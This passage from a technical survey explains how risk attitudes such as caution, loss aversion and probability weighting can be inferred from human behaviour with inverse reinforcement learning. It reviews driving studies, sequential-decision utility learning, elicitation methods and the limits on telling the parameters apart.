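| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
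| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths back, and the inferred envelope gave braking a probability between roughly 0.5 and 0.85. At one moment when the cars were close, the participant braked. The risk-sensitive model had given this a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model favoured manoeuvres that would have closed the gap further. The risk-neutral model did clearly better at four other moments, all when the cars were five or six lengths apart. At those moments, the risk-sensitive model predicted that the participant would brake earlier than they did, or accelerate or brake more gently than they did. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting.

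Participant 4 drove about three car lengths behind, and the two models did about equally well. The risk-neutral model did better only on this driver's speed and, by about 3%, on participant 3's sideways position and speed.

The models also gave different estimates of what the drivers valued. For participant 5, the risk-neutral model put a weight of 0.19 on getting too close and 0.23 on falling too far behind, whereas the risk-sensitive model put 0.07 and 0.64. If the risk-sensitive estimate is right, the risk-neutral model exaggerated the driver's dislike of closeness, much as it exaggerated the penalty for a collision in the delivery robot example. But for participant 2, the risk-neutral model put less weight on closeness than the risk-sensitive model did, 0.05 against 0.09. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the study is evidence about how well the models predict behaviour, and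 only indirectly about how well they infer rewards.

The earlier study by Majumdar and colleagues gave a more mixed result. Ten people used a joystick to follow a car that chose among five manoeuvres every two seconds. The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for eight of them, by as much as 30%. It did slightly worse for participant 8, who seemed risk-neutral, and much worse for participant 9, whose average error rose from 5.6 to 11.6. The two models' average errors across all ten people were almost the same, 5.9 and 6.0.

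### Caution or a mistaken belief?

For participant 9, the inferred envelope filled almost the whole space of distributions. An envelope that large describes someone who considers only the worst case, but Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the algorithm needed more data. It starts from the greatest possible caution and infers less only as observations rule that out.

Even a narrow envelope does not show why a driver is careful. The driver who leaves a gap of four car lengths may know that the chance of braking is 0.3 and use CVaR at α = 0.75, which raises it to 0.4. She may instead be unsure of the chance, or be risk-neutral and wrongly believe it is 0.4. In the joystick study, the lead car slowed down with a probability of only 2.5% at each change, so participants saw this less than once on average in the practice minute and had little basis for estimating how often it slowed down, or by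 how much. Majumdar and colleagues note that the most cautious driver backed off even further than their model predicted, perhaps from overestimating how much the lead car would slow.

Mistaken beliefs about how often the lead car brakes are a less natural explanation in the later study, where it braked about twelve times in a typical minute. But neither study included a risk-neutral model that used the driver's own, possibly wrong, probabilities. Such a model might account for some of the improvement, so it is unclear how much comes from caution.

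One participant, whom Chen and colleagues call risk-seeking, kept up a high speed while the gap to the car ahead was closing fast. The inferred envelope gave braking a low probability. The participant may equally well have been a risk-neutral or even cautious driver who did not expect the car ahead to brake.

### Choosing informative situations

Many demonstrations teach the learner nothing because they cut the envelope where earlier ones already have. Chen and colleagues observe that a robot often causes the events people respond to, so it can choose ones likely to be informative. For each possible manoeuvre, their algorithm predicts the directions in which the person's response would cut the envelope, then favours manoeuvres whose cuts would differ from earlier ones. In six simulated tasks, with 30 runs each, this made learning faster and less variable.

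Their test with human drivers is weaker. Participants used the simulator CARLA to follow a car that made random manoeuvres, and Chen and colleagues checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the informative ones. They avoided a direct comparison because people tend to change their driving style between runs. Their method also assumes that a person's envelope stays fixed, although they acknowledge that people adjust their view of the risks as they gain experience.

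In the similarly named *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot asks for help where its own learned behaviour might perform worst, but it does not estimate how cautious the person is. Other methods use CVaR without inferring anyone's risk attitude. Lacotte and colleagues train an imitator to do at least as well as the demonstrator in the worst cases. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) infers a distribution of rewards for each action, but in its main experiments it fixes the risk measure in advance, usually as CVaR at a level of 0.05.

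### What coherence rules out

Coherent measures cannot represent a reference point. By translation invariance, subtracting 20 or 30 minutes from every journey time lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the roads stays the same. A coherent measure therefore cannot reproduce prospect theory's prediction that the commuter switches to the motorway when she comes to regard 20 minutes as normal. To represent loss aversion, a designer can make penalties rise more steeply beyond some threshold, as Majumdar and colleagues did for drivers who overtook the lead car, but the learner then treats the asymmetry as part of what the person values.

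The axioms also exclude a taste for risk that does not come from optimism. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a delay lasts 0 or 60 minutes, and someone prefers this gamble to a certain 30-minute delay, whichever side of the coin brings the long delay. Both versions of the gamble must then score below 30. But the two delays always add up to 60 minutes, which scores 60, and subadditivity requires the score of the total to be no higher than the sum of the two scores, which is below 60. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts this preference if the person counts any delay as a loss.

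*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) uses a wider class of measures that need not be coherent. Each measure is a weighted sum of the possible outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and the weights can be negative. The class includes measures of pure spread, as well as value-at-risk, which is the cutoff where the worst outcomes begin and does not depend on how bad they get beyond it. The class can also represent risk seeking, but it still cannot represent a reference point, because adding a constant to both options changes their scores equally.

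Liu and colleagues' algorithm asks a person to choose between pairs of portfolios and updates the probability of each risk measure on a fixed list. It allows for some inconsistent answers, so no single answer rules out a measure. In simulations, it could provisionally identify the right measure after about 100 questions, even when the simulated person chose the preferred option only 60% of the time. When the true measure was not on the list, the algorithm settled on a similar one. It has not yet been tested on people, who may tire or change their minds over 100 questions.

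## How are risk attitudes learned from sequences of decisions?

A person's attitude to a risk can depend on how her earlier risky decisions turned out. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of someone choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have won nothing so far, but to find the gamble more attractive if an earlier decision has brought them €1,000.

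A utility function over total winnings can produce this pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the gamble has a 40% chance of paying out and that her utility is the square root of her total:

| Already won | Utility of taking the €50 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | √50 = 7.07 | 0.4 × √150 = 4.90 |
| €1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | 0.4 × √1,150 + 0.6 × √1,000 = 32.54 |

She takes the €50 in the first case and gambles in the second. Standard IRL cannot represent this because it models behaviour as a policy that depends only on the current state, meaning the situation the person is in now. If she faces this choice equally often with €0 and with €1,000, she gambles half the time overall. A learner that ignores her winnings and assumes noisy rationality therefore infers that she is indifferent, although she has a definite preference in each case.

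This problem does not arise for people who are risk-neutral or have the exponential utility −exp(−cx), because past winnings do not affect their choices. With exponential utility, past winnings multiply the utility of every option by the same factor.

### Adding past winnings to the state

Bäuerle and Rieder showed in 2014 how to plan for a person whose utility depends on her total reward. The planner adds the reward accumulated so far to the state, so having €0 and having €1,000 become different states. It then sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, where the reward is the utility of the final total. The planner can solve this as an ordinary planning problem by working backwards from the end.

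The drawback is the number of possible totals. With four states and three actions, each step has up to 12 different rewards, so five steps could produce up to 12⁵ (about 249,000) totals. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a grid. If the grid spacing is 1% of the largest reward, only 501 totals are possible after five steps.

### Prospect theory inside Q-learning

An earlier approach, by Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the ordinary state and changes how the person learns from experience. They start from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, it computes a prediction error:

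y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, not the weighting exponent of prospect theory. The error y measures how much better things went than expected. Ordinary Q-learning adds a small multiple of y to its estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar replace y with v(y), where v is a value function like the one in prospect theory. With the reference point at zero, any outcome better than the person expected counts as a gain.

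The estimate settles where the average of v(y) is zero. For the 40% chance of €150, with λ = 2.25 and no curvature, this means

0.4 × (150 − Q) = 2.25 × 0.6 × Q

and Q is about 34, whereas the average payoff is 60. The model therefore predicts that the person takes the €50. But it predicts the same choice if she already has €1,000. Even adding her winnings to the state would not help, because they don't affect any of the rewards still to come.

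To infer someone's value function v, Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that her choices are noisily rational with respect to Q. Their method is given the rewards, and it adjusts the parameters of v by gradient descent to make her observed actions as probable as possible. The usual prospect-theory value function is infinitely steep at the reference point, which disrupts the calculation, so they also tried a slightly shifted version with a finite slope.

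They first tested the method on simulated agents crossing a grid with a goal worth +1, a trap worth −1, and small rewards or penalties elsewhere. Moves went in the intended direction 93% of the time. The researchers measured the error as the total variation distance between the true and learned action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With 1,000 paths from each agent, the average error for prospect-style agents was between 0.01 and 0.05.

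They also fitted an exponential value function to 10,000 paths from an agent with a prospect-theory value function. The error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct model. The wrong model still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so matching that path is weak evidence that a learner has inferred the right kind of risk attitude. In a separate test, the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes about four times as much data. This is a problem for studies of people, who rarely provide thousands of demonstrations.

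In the second test, passengers decided whether to accept the current price of a ride or wait. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated price changes and travel times from Uber data for Washington, D.C. When the price was at its highest, 2.2 times the normal level, it had a 45% chance of being lower three minutes later. But waiting carried a penalty, and passengers' satisfaction with the ride declined over time. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride. The learned policies came within about 0.013 of the true ones on average.

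The passengers were simulated, however, so the test shows that the algorithm can fit its own model in a realistic market, not that real passengers behave this way. A close match between policies also doesn't guarantee accurate parameters, since different value functions can produce nearly the same behaviour.

### A separate utility function

Lazzati and Metelli represent the person's task and her risk attitude separately. They assume that she maximises

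E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where the rewards r describe the task and the curvature of the utility function U describes her attitude to risk over the whole sequence of H decisions. If nothing in the environment is random, every increasing U leads to the same behaviour, so only risky decisions provide evidence about it.

Their learner is given the rewards, which is plausible if they are sums of money, and has to find U. One of their algorithms starts with a guess and computes the best policy for it, using the expanded state. It then compares the totals this policy produces with the totals the person reaches. It raises U for totals she reaches more often than the policy does, lowers U for those she reaches less often, and repeats. Another algorithm checks whether a proposed U fits by calculating how much expected utility she would give up if that were her true utility function.

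Usually many utility functions fit. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, here converted to euros, a person prefers equal chances of €0, €250, €750 and €1,000 to an even chance of €250 or €750. Both of these utility functions explain her choice:

| | €0 | €250 | €750 | €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Utility B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Now suppose we replace the even chance of €250 or €750 with a 30% chance of €1,000 and otherwise nothing. This new option has an expected utility of 0.597 under both functions. The four-way gamble is worth 0.505 under A and 0.748 under B, so she would switch under A but not under B. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a disagreement can also arise when the rewards change and the probabilities stay the same. An assistant that imitates her by maximising the wrong function can also perform badly under her true one,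 even in the original environment.

Her choice in the new environment would rule out one of the two functions. More generally, Lazzati and Metelli prove that behaviour across environments identifies U exactly if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. But the theorem assumes that the learner sees all her optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards. It shows that varied environments can solve the problem in principle, but not how many a learner needs for a useful estimate.

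Exact identification may not always be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a theorem for ordinary reward inference that applies when the training environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states. It guarantees that a learned reward transfers to new environments even if the data do not fully identify it.

### Fifteen lab members

Lazzati and Metelli also tried their model on 15 lab members, who described how they would play a game of five decisions. The game had four levels, low, medium, high and top, with payments of €0, €30, €100 and €500. Players started at medium. At each step, they could collect the level's payment and stay there, collect twice as much with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level (unless they were already at the lowest), or collect nothing and have a one-in-three chance of moving up. The participants knew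 all the payments and probabilities, and answered questions about 33 combinations of level, step and winnings so far.

Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on their winnings. This is consistent with the €1,000 example, but the sample is very small and came from a research lab. Even for a random sample of 15 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 38% to 88%. The questions also drew attention to past winnings by varying them explicitly. Inconsistent answers could also look like a response to winnings, which is a real possibility given how much Tversky and Kahneman's subjects varied when they priced the same gamble twice.

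The researchers then compared four utility functions by the share of the best achievable utility that each participant's policy gave up, where a lower figure means a better fit:

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| The participant's own, estimated from one-off gambles | 22% |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

This result may not be evidence of risk aversion, because the measure itself tends to give smaller shortfalls under the square root. Someone who settles for half of a guaranteed payment gives up 29% of the utility under the square root, 50% under the linear function and 75% under the square. No participant had a larger shortfall under the square root than under the linear function, or under the linear function than under the square.

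The participants' own utility functions did no better, which is more surprising. These functions came from a standard method in which people state what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as a smaller sum for certain. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that either people cannot apply the same utility function to a series of decisions, or the square root happens to suit this game. For participants 4 and 11, all four functions fitted to within about 1%, so these participants' answers revealed almost nothing about their risk attitudes.

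People may also respond to past outcomes because they are learning the odds. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) studied 23 students in Beijing who pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned 10 points, but if a balloon burst, the student lost all the points earned on it. The best strategy was to stop at 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29. Bursts lowered that average by cutting some attempts short. About a quarter of the balloons burst, which suggests that the students were typically aiming for only about 33 pumps.

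The students did not know how likely a burst was, so they may have been cautious, pessimistic or both. The researchers used ordinary IRL and included earlier outcomes among the features of the reward. The more cautious half of the students gave more weight to whether the previous balloon had burst at the same size. This method treats those outcomes as part of what a student values, when they may only have changed the student's estimate of the odds. The lab members' game avoids this ambiguity because the players knew the probabilities.

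### When the risk is another person

In a game with several players, much of the uncertainty is about what the others will do. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) combines CPT with a model of limited strategic reasoning called quantal level-k. A level-0 player reacts to the other player's move. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1. Each player applies CPT to the predicted probabilities of the other's actions and chooses by quantal response, which is the same formula as noisy rationality.

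In one simulation, two players left a room by different doors. When both were at level 1 and risk-neutral, each expected the other to yield, and they often collided. Probability weighting reduced these collisions because it made each player underestimate the chance that the other would yield. But at level 2 it made players overestimate that chance and behave more aggressively, so fewer pairs got out safely. The same bias can therefore make a person more careful or less careful, depending on what she expects of others.

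The inverse algorithm estimates both players' rewards, their weighting exponents and their reasoning levels together. As it watches each move, it updates its beliefs about the levels by Bayes' rule, and it adjusts the rewards and exponents by gradient ascent to make the observed moves more probable. With 100 simulated demonstrations, it identified the reasoning level correctly 86% of the time for one player and 92% for the other. The estimated rewards were also closer to the true ones than those from a risk-neutral baseline:

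| Correlation with the true rewards | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral baseline | 0.615 | 0.462 |
| CPT with levels of reasoning | 0.865 | 0.893 |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from CPT, because the baseline also lacked the levels of reasoning and treated the other player's whole path as known in advance. Tian and colleagues kept all rewards positive and set the reference point at zero, so there were no losses with which to test loss aversion. The players followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumed, and their choices depended only on the current state, not on past rewards.

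### Learning the reward and the utility together

Tian and colleagues' experiment shows that a learner can estimate rewards and one risk parameter together if it assumes the rest of the model. Learning rewards together with an unrestricted utility function is much harder, and Lazzati and Metelli leave it to future work.

One reason is that the learner can't add past winnings to the state without knowing how much reward each past step brought, which is what it is trying to infer. Otherwise, it would have to record the entire sequence of past states and actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

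Another reason is that behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous even without risk attitudes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, even if a noisily rational person's discount factor and environment are known, her behaviour fixes the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state. For example, someone who is paid €10 on entering a building and charged €10 on leaving has no reason to change her plans if she has to leave eventually and doesn't discount the future. An unknown utility function U adds more ambiguity, because doubling every reward doesn't change her choices if U is stretched to match.

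Caution can also be part of the reward itself. A person may value each payment at its square root and add up the results, or add up the payments and take the square root of the total. Both lead to the same choice in a single decision with no earlier winnings, but a sequence of decisions can distinguish them, because past winnings affect her choices only if the square root applies to the total. The learner therefore has to keep track of those winnings. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits part of the state, the learned reward can end up including beliefs and constraints that belong elsewhere.

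Recent work has mostly avoided the joint problem by fixing one of the unknowns. Lazzati and Metelli describe a 2024 result by Cao, Wu and Xu that gives conditions under which a person's behaviour identifies both her utilities and how she discounts the future. In the model behind that result, however, utility applies to the reward at each moment, not to the total. Wu and colleagues fix the risk measure in advance and use it mainly to learn the distribution of rewards.

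Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train an agent to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of total rewards, including its spread and worst cases, without estimating a utility function. They prove that the agent can do this exactly by taking each action as often as the demonstrator did in the same state, at the same step and with the same reward so far. An agent that bases its actions only on the state and the step can fail badly. In one three-step example, where totals range from 0 to 3, its distribution is always at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's, measured by the average distance the totals would have to move to make the two match.

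The main algorithms again must be given the reward. A version for unknown rewards must be given a model of the environment, and it relies on an idealised subroutine for the hardest part of the computation. An agent that copies a distribution also does not learn a utility function, so it cannot predict which risks the demonstrator would take if the odds changed.

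## Can reward, utility curvature and probability weighting be told apart?

Suppose someone says that a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is worth $35 to her. She may get less satisfaction from each extra dollar, in which case a utility of x^0.66 explains her answer. Or she may value every dollar equally but treat a 50% chance as though it were 35%, which corresponds to an exponent γ of about 0.5 in the 1992 weighting formula. The difference matters to an assistant that has to know what money is worth to her, because $100 is worth about 1.6 times as much as $50 under the curved utility and twice as much under the linear one.

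More questions about 50% chances don't help. If the prize rises to $200, both explanations predict an answer of $70, and they agree about every other prize too. They disagree about other probabilities:

| Chance of $100 | Curved utility, undistorted probabilities | Straight utility, distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 | $20 |
| 50% | $35 | $35 |
| 90% | $85 | $59 |

If she answers $20 to the 10% question, utility curvature alone can't explain her answers, but it could still be part of the explanation. Someone with a utility of x^0.66 who treats chances of 10%, 50% and 90% as 34%, 50% and 70% would give exactly the answers in the last column. In general, raising the utility function and the decision weights to the same power leaves the price of every such gamble unchanged. The learner can therefore separate the two using questions about a single prize only if it assumes a formula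 for the weights.

The question works better if the gamble's worse outcome is $50 instead of nothing. The person with straight utility then values the gamble at $67.50, while both people with curved utility value it at about $73.50. This works for any weighting formula, but we still have to assume that utility is a power function.

### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a way to measure utility without assuming a formula for utility or probability weighting. In one experiment, Wakker and Deneffe asked finance researchers and economics students to imagine choosing between two foreign investments whose returns depended on an election, without giving them any probabilities.

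If candidate 1 won, the common investment paid 80 and the new one paid only 10, in thousands of German marks for the researchers. If candidate 2 won, the common investment paid 100 and the new one paid Y. Each participant stated the Y that made the two investments equally attractive. The next question put that answer in place of the 100, and so on. The average answers of 13 researchers were:

| Common investment pays, if candidate 2 wins | New investment must pay | Difference |
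|---|---|---|
| 100 | 215 | 115 |
| 215 | 345 | 130 |
| 345 | 503 | 158 |
| 503 | 709 | 206 |

Each difference has to make up for the same sacrifice, which is getting 10 instead of 80 if candidate 1 wins. Treating the averages as one person's answers, and writing s for the decision weight on a win by candidate 2, gives

s[u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − s)[u(80) − u(10)] = s[u(345) − u(215)]

The weight s cancels, so going from 100 to 215 adds as much utility as going from 215 to 345. The second increase is larger, which shows that utility is concave. The experimenter does not need to know the probability that candidate 2 wins or how the participant weights it. Under CPT, s is the same across questions only if candidate 2's victory always brings the better outcome and no outcome is a loss, and the questions meet both conditions.

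A second experiment used operations and years of life instead of investments and money. Wakker and Deneffe compared the results with those of the usual method, which asks what certain outcome is as good as a 50–50 gamble. The usual method put the halfway point in utility 39% of the way up the range for life years and 46% for money, which suggests that utility curves more for life years. The trade-off method put them at 46% for life years and 47.5% for money. If the trade-off answers are right, people value extra years much as they value extra money, and their greater caution about life comes from how they respond to uncertainty.

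The method takes more questions, and errors accumulate because each answer goes into the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth answer is about three times as inaccurate as the first. About a fifth of the participants (16 of 81) kept the differences equal. They may have had linear utility functions or found an easy rule for answering. All the choices were hypothetical.

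### Measuring weights and loss aversion

Once the experimenter has a series of outcomes equally spaced in utility, they can use it to measure probability weighting. *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000) introduced a two-step method of this kind. Suppose the middle outcome is halfway in utility between the lowest and the highest. The experimenter asks the person what chance of getting the highest outcome, and otherwise the lowest, would be as good as getting the middle one for certain. The chance the person names has a decision weight of 0.5.

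Wakker and Deneffe's data on life years allow a rough version of this calculation, but the results are inconsistent. Twenty participants stated what chance of the longest life they would accept in place of a certain outcome. On average, they required a 53.5% chance to give up an outcome a quarter of the way up the utility scale, which implies a weight of about 0.25 for that chance. But the answers of all 41 participants to the 50–50 gambles imply a weight of about 0.42 for a 50% chance. One person could not sensibly give a 50% chance more weight than a 53.5% chance. The groups differ and the figures are averages, but the gap is large. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people pay more attention to whatever they have to adjust, so those who answer with a probability worry more about the risk, an effect that neither utility nor probability weighting represents.

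Loss aversion requires a comparison between gains and losses. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, extended the trade-off method to measure it without assuming formulas. For illustration, take someone with the 1992 parameters who will win $100 if a coin lands heads. The experimenter asks three questions:

1. What loss on tails would make the whole gamble no better than nothing? She answers $36.
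2. What certain gain is as good as winning $100 on heads, with nothing on tails? She answers $37.
3. What certain loss is as bad as losing $36 on tails, with nothing on heads? She answers $15.

The two halves of the gamble cancel out in her first answer, so a certain gain of $37 must matter to her exactly as much as a certain loss of $15, whatever weights she gives to heads and tails. A trade-off sequence on each side of zero can then trace the rest of her value function.

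### Fitting all the parameters at once

These methods need carefully chained questions, which a learner that only observes behaviour cannot ask. The usual alternative is to collect choices between assorted gambles and find the parameter values that make those choices most probable. But very different values can fit the choices almost equally well.

Loss aversion and curvature are easy to confuse. *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011) found that CPT can produce loss aversion without its loss-aversion parameter, λ, unless the researcher constrains the other parameters. Suppose λ is 1 but the exponent is 0.6 for gains and 0.8 for losses. A loss of $100 then matters 2.5 times as much as a gain of $100, the same as if λ were 2.5 and the exponents were equal. A researcher can tell the two apart only by using gambles over other amounts. For example, a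 loss of $10 would matter 1.6 times as much as an equal gain with the unequal exponents, but 2.5 times as much with a λ of 2.5 and equal exponents. When the exponents differ, λ also depends on the unit of money, so the same preferences have a λ of 1 in dollars and about 0.4 in cents.

A common test of loss aversion asks people to accept or reject 50–50 gambles, such as winning $20 or losing $10. In these gambles, the loss-aversion parameter λ is always multiplied by the weight of a 50% chance of losing and divided by the weight of a 50% chance of winning, so the answers can't distinguish stronger loss aversion from a heavier weight on the chance of losing. Even apart from this problem, the test can't accurately measure an individual's loss aversion, according to Walasek and Stewart's *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*.

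Noise in people's choices makes utility curvature harder to identify. Suppose someone chooses a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100 six times out of ten. A utility of x^0.66 with θ = 0.42 explains this, and so does the more cautious x^0.5 with θ = 0.31. If the certain sum falls to $20, the first model predicts that she will take it 21% of the time and the second 46%, so a wider range of offers would help to tell them apart.

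The form of the noise also matters. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) showed that when people's preferences fluctuate and they also make response errors, they can look consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking even if their underlying preferences maximise expected value. Similarly, people who follow expected utility theory can look as if they distort probabilities.

The fluctuations don't average out, as a small example shows. Suppose a person's utility exponent is 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half, and she has to choose between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100, with θ = 0.1. When her exponent is 0.8, the options differ by about 3 units of utility, and she takes the $50 57% of the time. When it is 1.2, they differ by about 16 units, and she takes the $50 only 16% of the time. Overall she takes it 37% of the time, whereas someone whose exponent was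 always 1, her average, would take it half the time. A learner that assumes a fixed exponent will therefore infer that she likes risk.

Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, show that the choice of model can change the conclusion. Their least flexible model gave an exponent above 1 for losses, which contradicts prospect theory's claim that people generally seek risk when facing losses. A more flexible model, which let the value function take a different shape near zero and allowed for effects of certainty, fitted better and gave estimates at or below 1. They also found that choices among gains were more predictable than choices involving losses. A learner that assumes the same noise everywhere could wrongly attribute that difference to the person's values.

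### Testing the method on simulated people

We can test whether data identify the parameters by simulating people with known parameters, fitting the model to their choices and checking whether the estimates match. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, did this for a simplified version of CPT with gains only. They picked 200 random pairs of gambles and simulated 300 choosers, 100 each with utility exponents of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They fixed the other parameters at their true values and estimated only the exponent.

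Even in this favourable case, the estimates clustered tightly around the truth only when the exponent was 0.8, and were much more spread out when it was 0.2. At 0.8, the values of $10 and $100 differ by about 33 units. At 0.2, they differ by less than 1, so the noise hides most of the difference and a small change in the exponent hardly changes what the person chooses.

When Sloman and colleagues estimated the exponent and the probability weighting together, the weighting estimates were also more precise for choosers with a high exponent. A data set may therefore show how one person weights probabilities but not how another does.

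Choosing more informative gambles helped only partly. In 2014, Broomell and Bhatia developed measures of how well a set of gambles discriminates between parameter values, but these did not account for differences between ranges of values. Sloman and colleagues selected the 200 pairs, out of 1,000, that should be most informative about exponents between 0.1 and 0.3. This improved the estimates for choosers with exponents of 0.2 and 0.5, but made them slightly less precise for choosers with an exponent of 0.8.

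Researchers who infer rewards can use the same test on behaviour recorded outside a designed experiment. Putkonen, Nioche and colleagues (2022) applied it to two models of risky choice with data from a turn-based game, and they propose it as a warning against overconfidence in inferred parameters. A team with a log of car journeys could simulate drivers with various risk attitudes on the same roads and check whether its algorithm can tell those attitudes apart. If it can't, its estimates are unreliable even if real drivers follow the model.

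### Using other people's answers and choosing better questions

Hierarchical models estimate everyone's parameters together, on the assumption that they come from a common distribution. Suppose that λ in the population has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that one person's choices alone suggest a λ of 4 with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is 2.4, because the population mean gets four times the weight of the person's own, less precise estimate.

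Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, use this information to choose between sets of parameters that fit almost equally well, and find that it makes estimates for individuals more reliable. Balcombe and Fraser add that it lets researchers use flexible models without leaving every parameter completely free. However, when a person's choices cannot separate λ from curvature, the model relies on other people's choices to separate them. The resulting estimates will be wrong for someone who is unusual, and an assistant that serves her individually may not discover the error unless she faces different choices.

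Adaptive methods instead choose each question based on the previous answers. After the woman in the opening example says $35, a computer could look for the question on which the remaining explanations' predictions differ most. A 90% chance of $100 would be a good choice, because the predictions differ by $26, compared with $17 for a 10% chance. As Sloman and colleagues point out, such methods could avoid having to choose one set of questions for everybody, but they can't improve data that already exist. They also depend on which explanations are considered. If the computer considers only power utility and one weighting formula, it won't choose questions to reveal the effect of the answer format.

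### When the learner must also discover the outcomes

In most of these experiments, the researcher states the amounts of money and the probabilities. Someone designing a robot to learn from a person's behaviour must also work out which outcomes matter to that person, how much they matter and what the person regards as normal.

Utility curvature only makes sense for outcomes that come in amounts. If the outcomes are "a scenic drive" and "a missed meeting", we can infer at most one value for each from choices, and splitting that value into a reward and a utility of the reward is arbitrary. The split is meaningful for minutes or money, or when rewards add up over time, as in the game that Lazzati and Metelli's lab members played.

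Loss aversion is harder to separate from reward. The operator of the delivery robot had a λ of 2.25 and lost about 10 in a collision. A learner could vary the chance of a collision to discover how her decision weights change with probability, but her choices depend on λ only through its product with the loss, which is about 23. Someone with no loss aversion who lost 23 in a collision would make the same choices at every probability. If the only loss is a repair bill of known size, the learner can work out λ. If the harm has no such measure, the learner would need to see her treat it as a loss in one situation and treat avoiding it as a gain in another.

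That in turn requires the right reference point. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) estimated the full theory from the choices of undergraduates and MBA students who faced real payments and losses. Most behaved as if they considered only the net payment, even when the experimenters presented it as a loss. Someone who receives $50 and then loses $20, for example, may simply see a gain of $30. For her the gamble contains no losses, so it provides no evidence about λ, and a model that assumes a reference point of $50 will attribute her caution to the wrong cause.

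Beliefs about what happens next add more unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares reward inference with the methods economists use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. In a problem with ten states and two actions, its formula gives 211 unknowns for the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but even unlimited data on behaviour provide only ten independent choice probabilities.

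Knowing the value of each outcome can reduce the number of unknowns. The survey describes a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing is worth 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the direction of the serves how players think each direction affects their chance of winning. A win-or-lose game also helps separate risk attitudes from beliefs, because with only two outcomes, the curvature of utility doesn't affect which serve is best. Neither does distorting the overall chance of winning, as long as a higher chance always gets a higher weight. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal serves to mistaken beliefs.

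Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. According to the survey, reward-learning methods implicitly make the same assumption when they use observed transitions without modelling them.

Another way to reduce the unknowns is to assume the reward of one action in every state. Lee and colleagues, who studied readers of serialised fiction, set the value of stopping to zero and then inferred the value of reading on. But a wrong assumption can go unnoticed, because the model may still fit the observed behaviour perfectly. In an extreme example from the survey, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often a person chooses it always reproduces her behaviour, but can predict the wrong choices when the environment changes.

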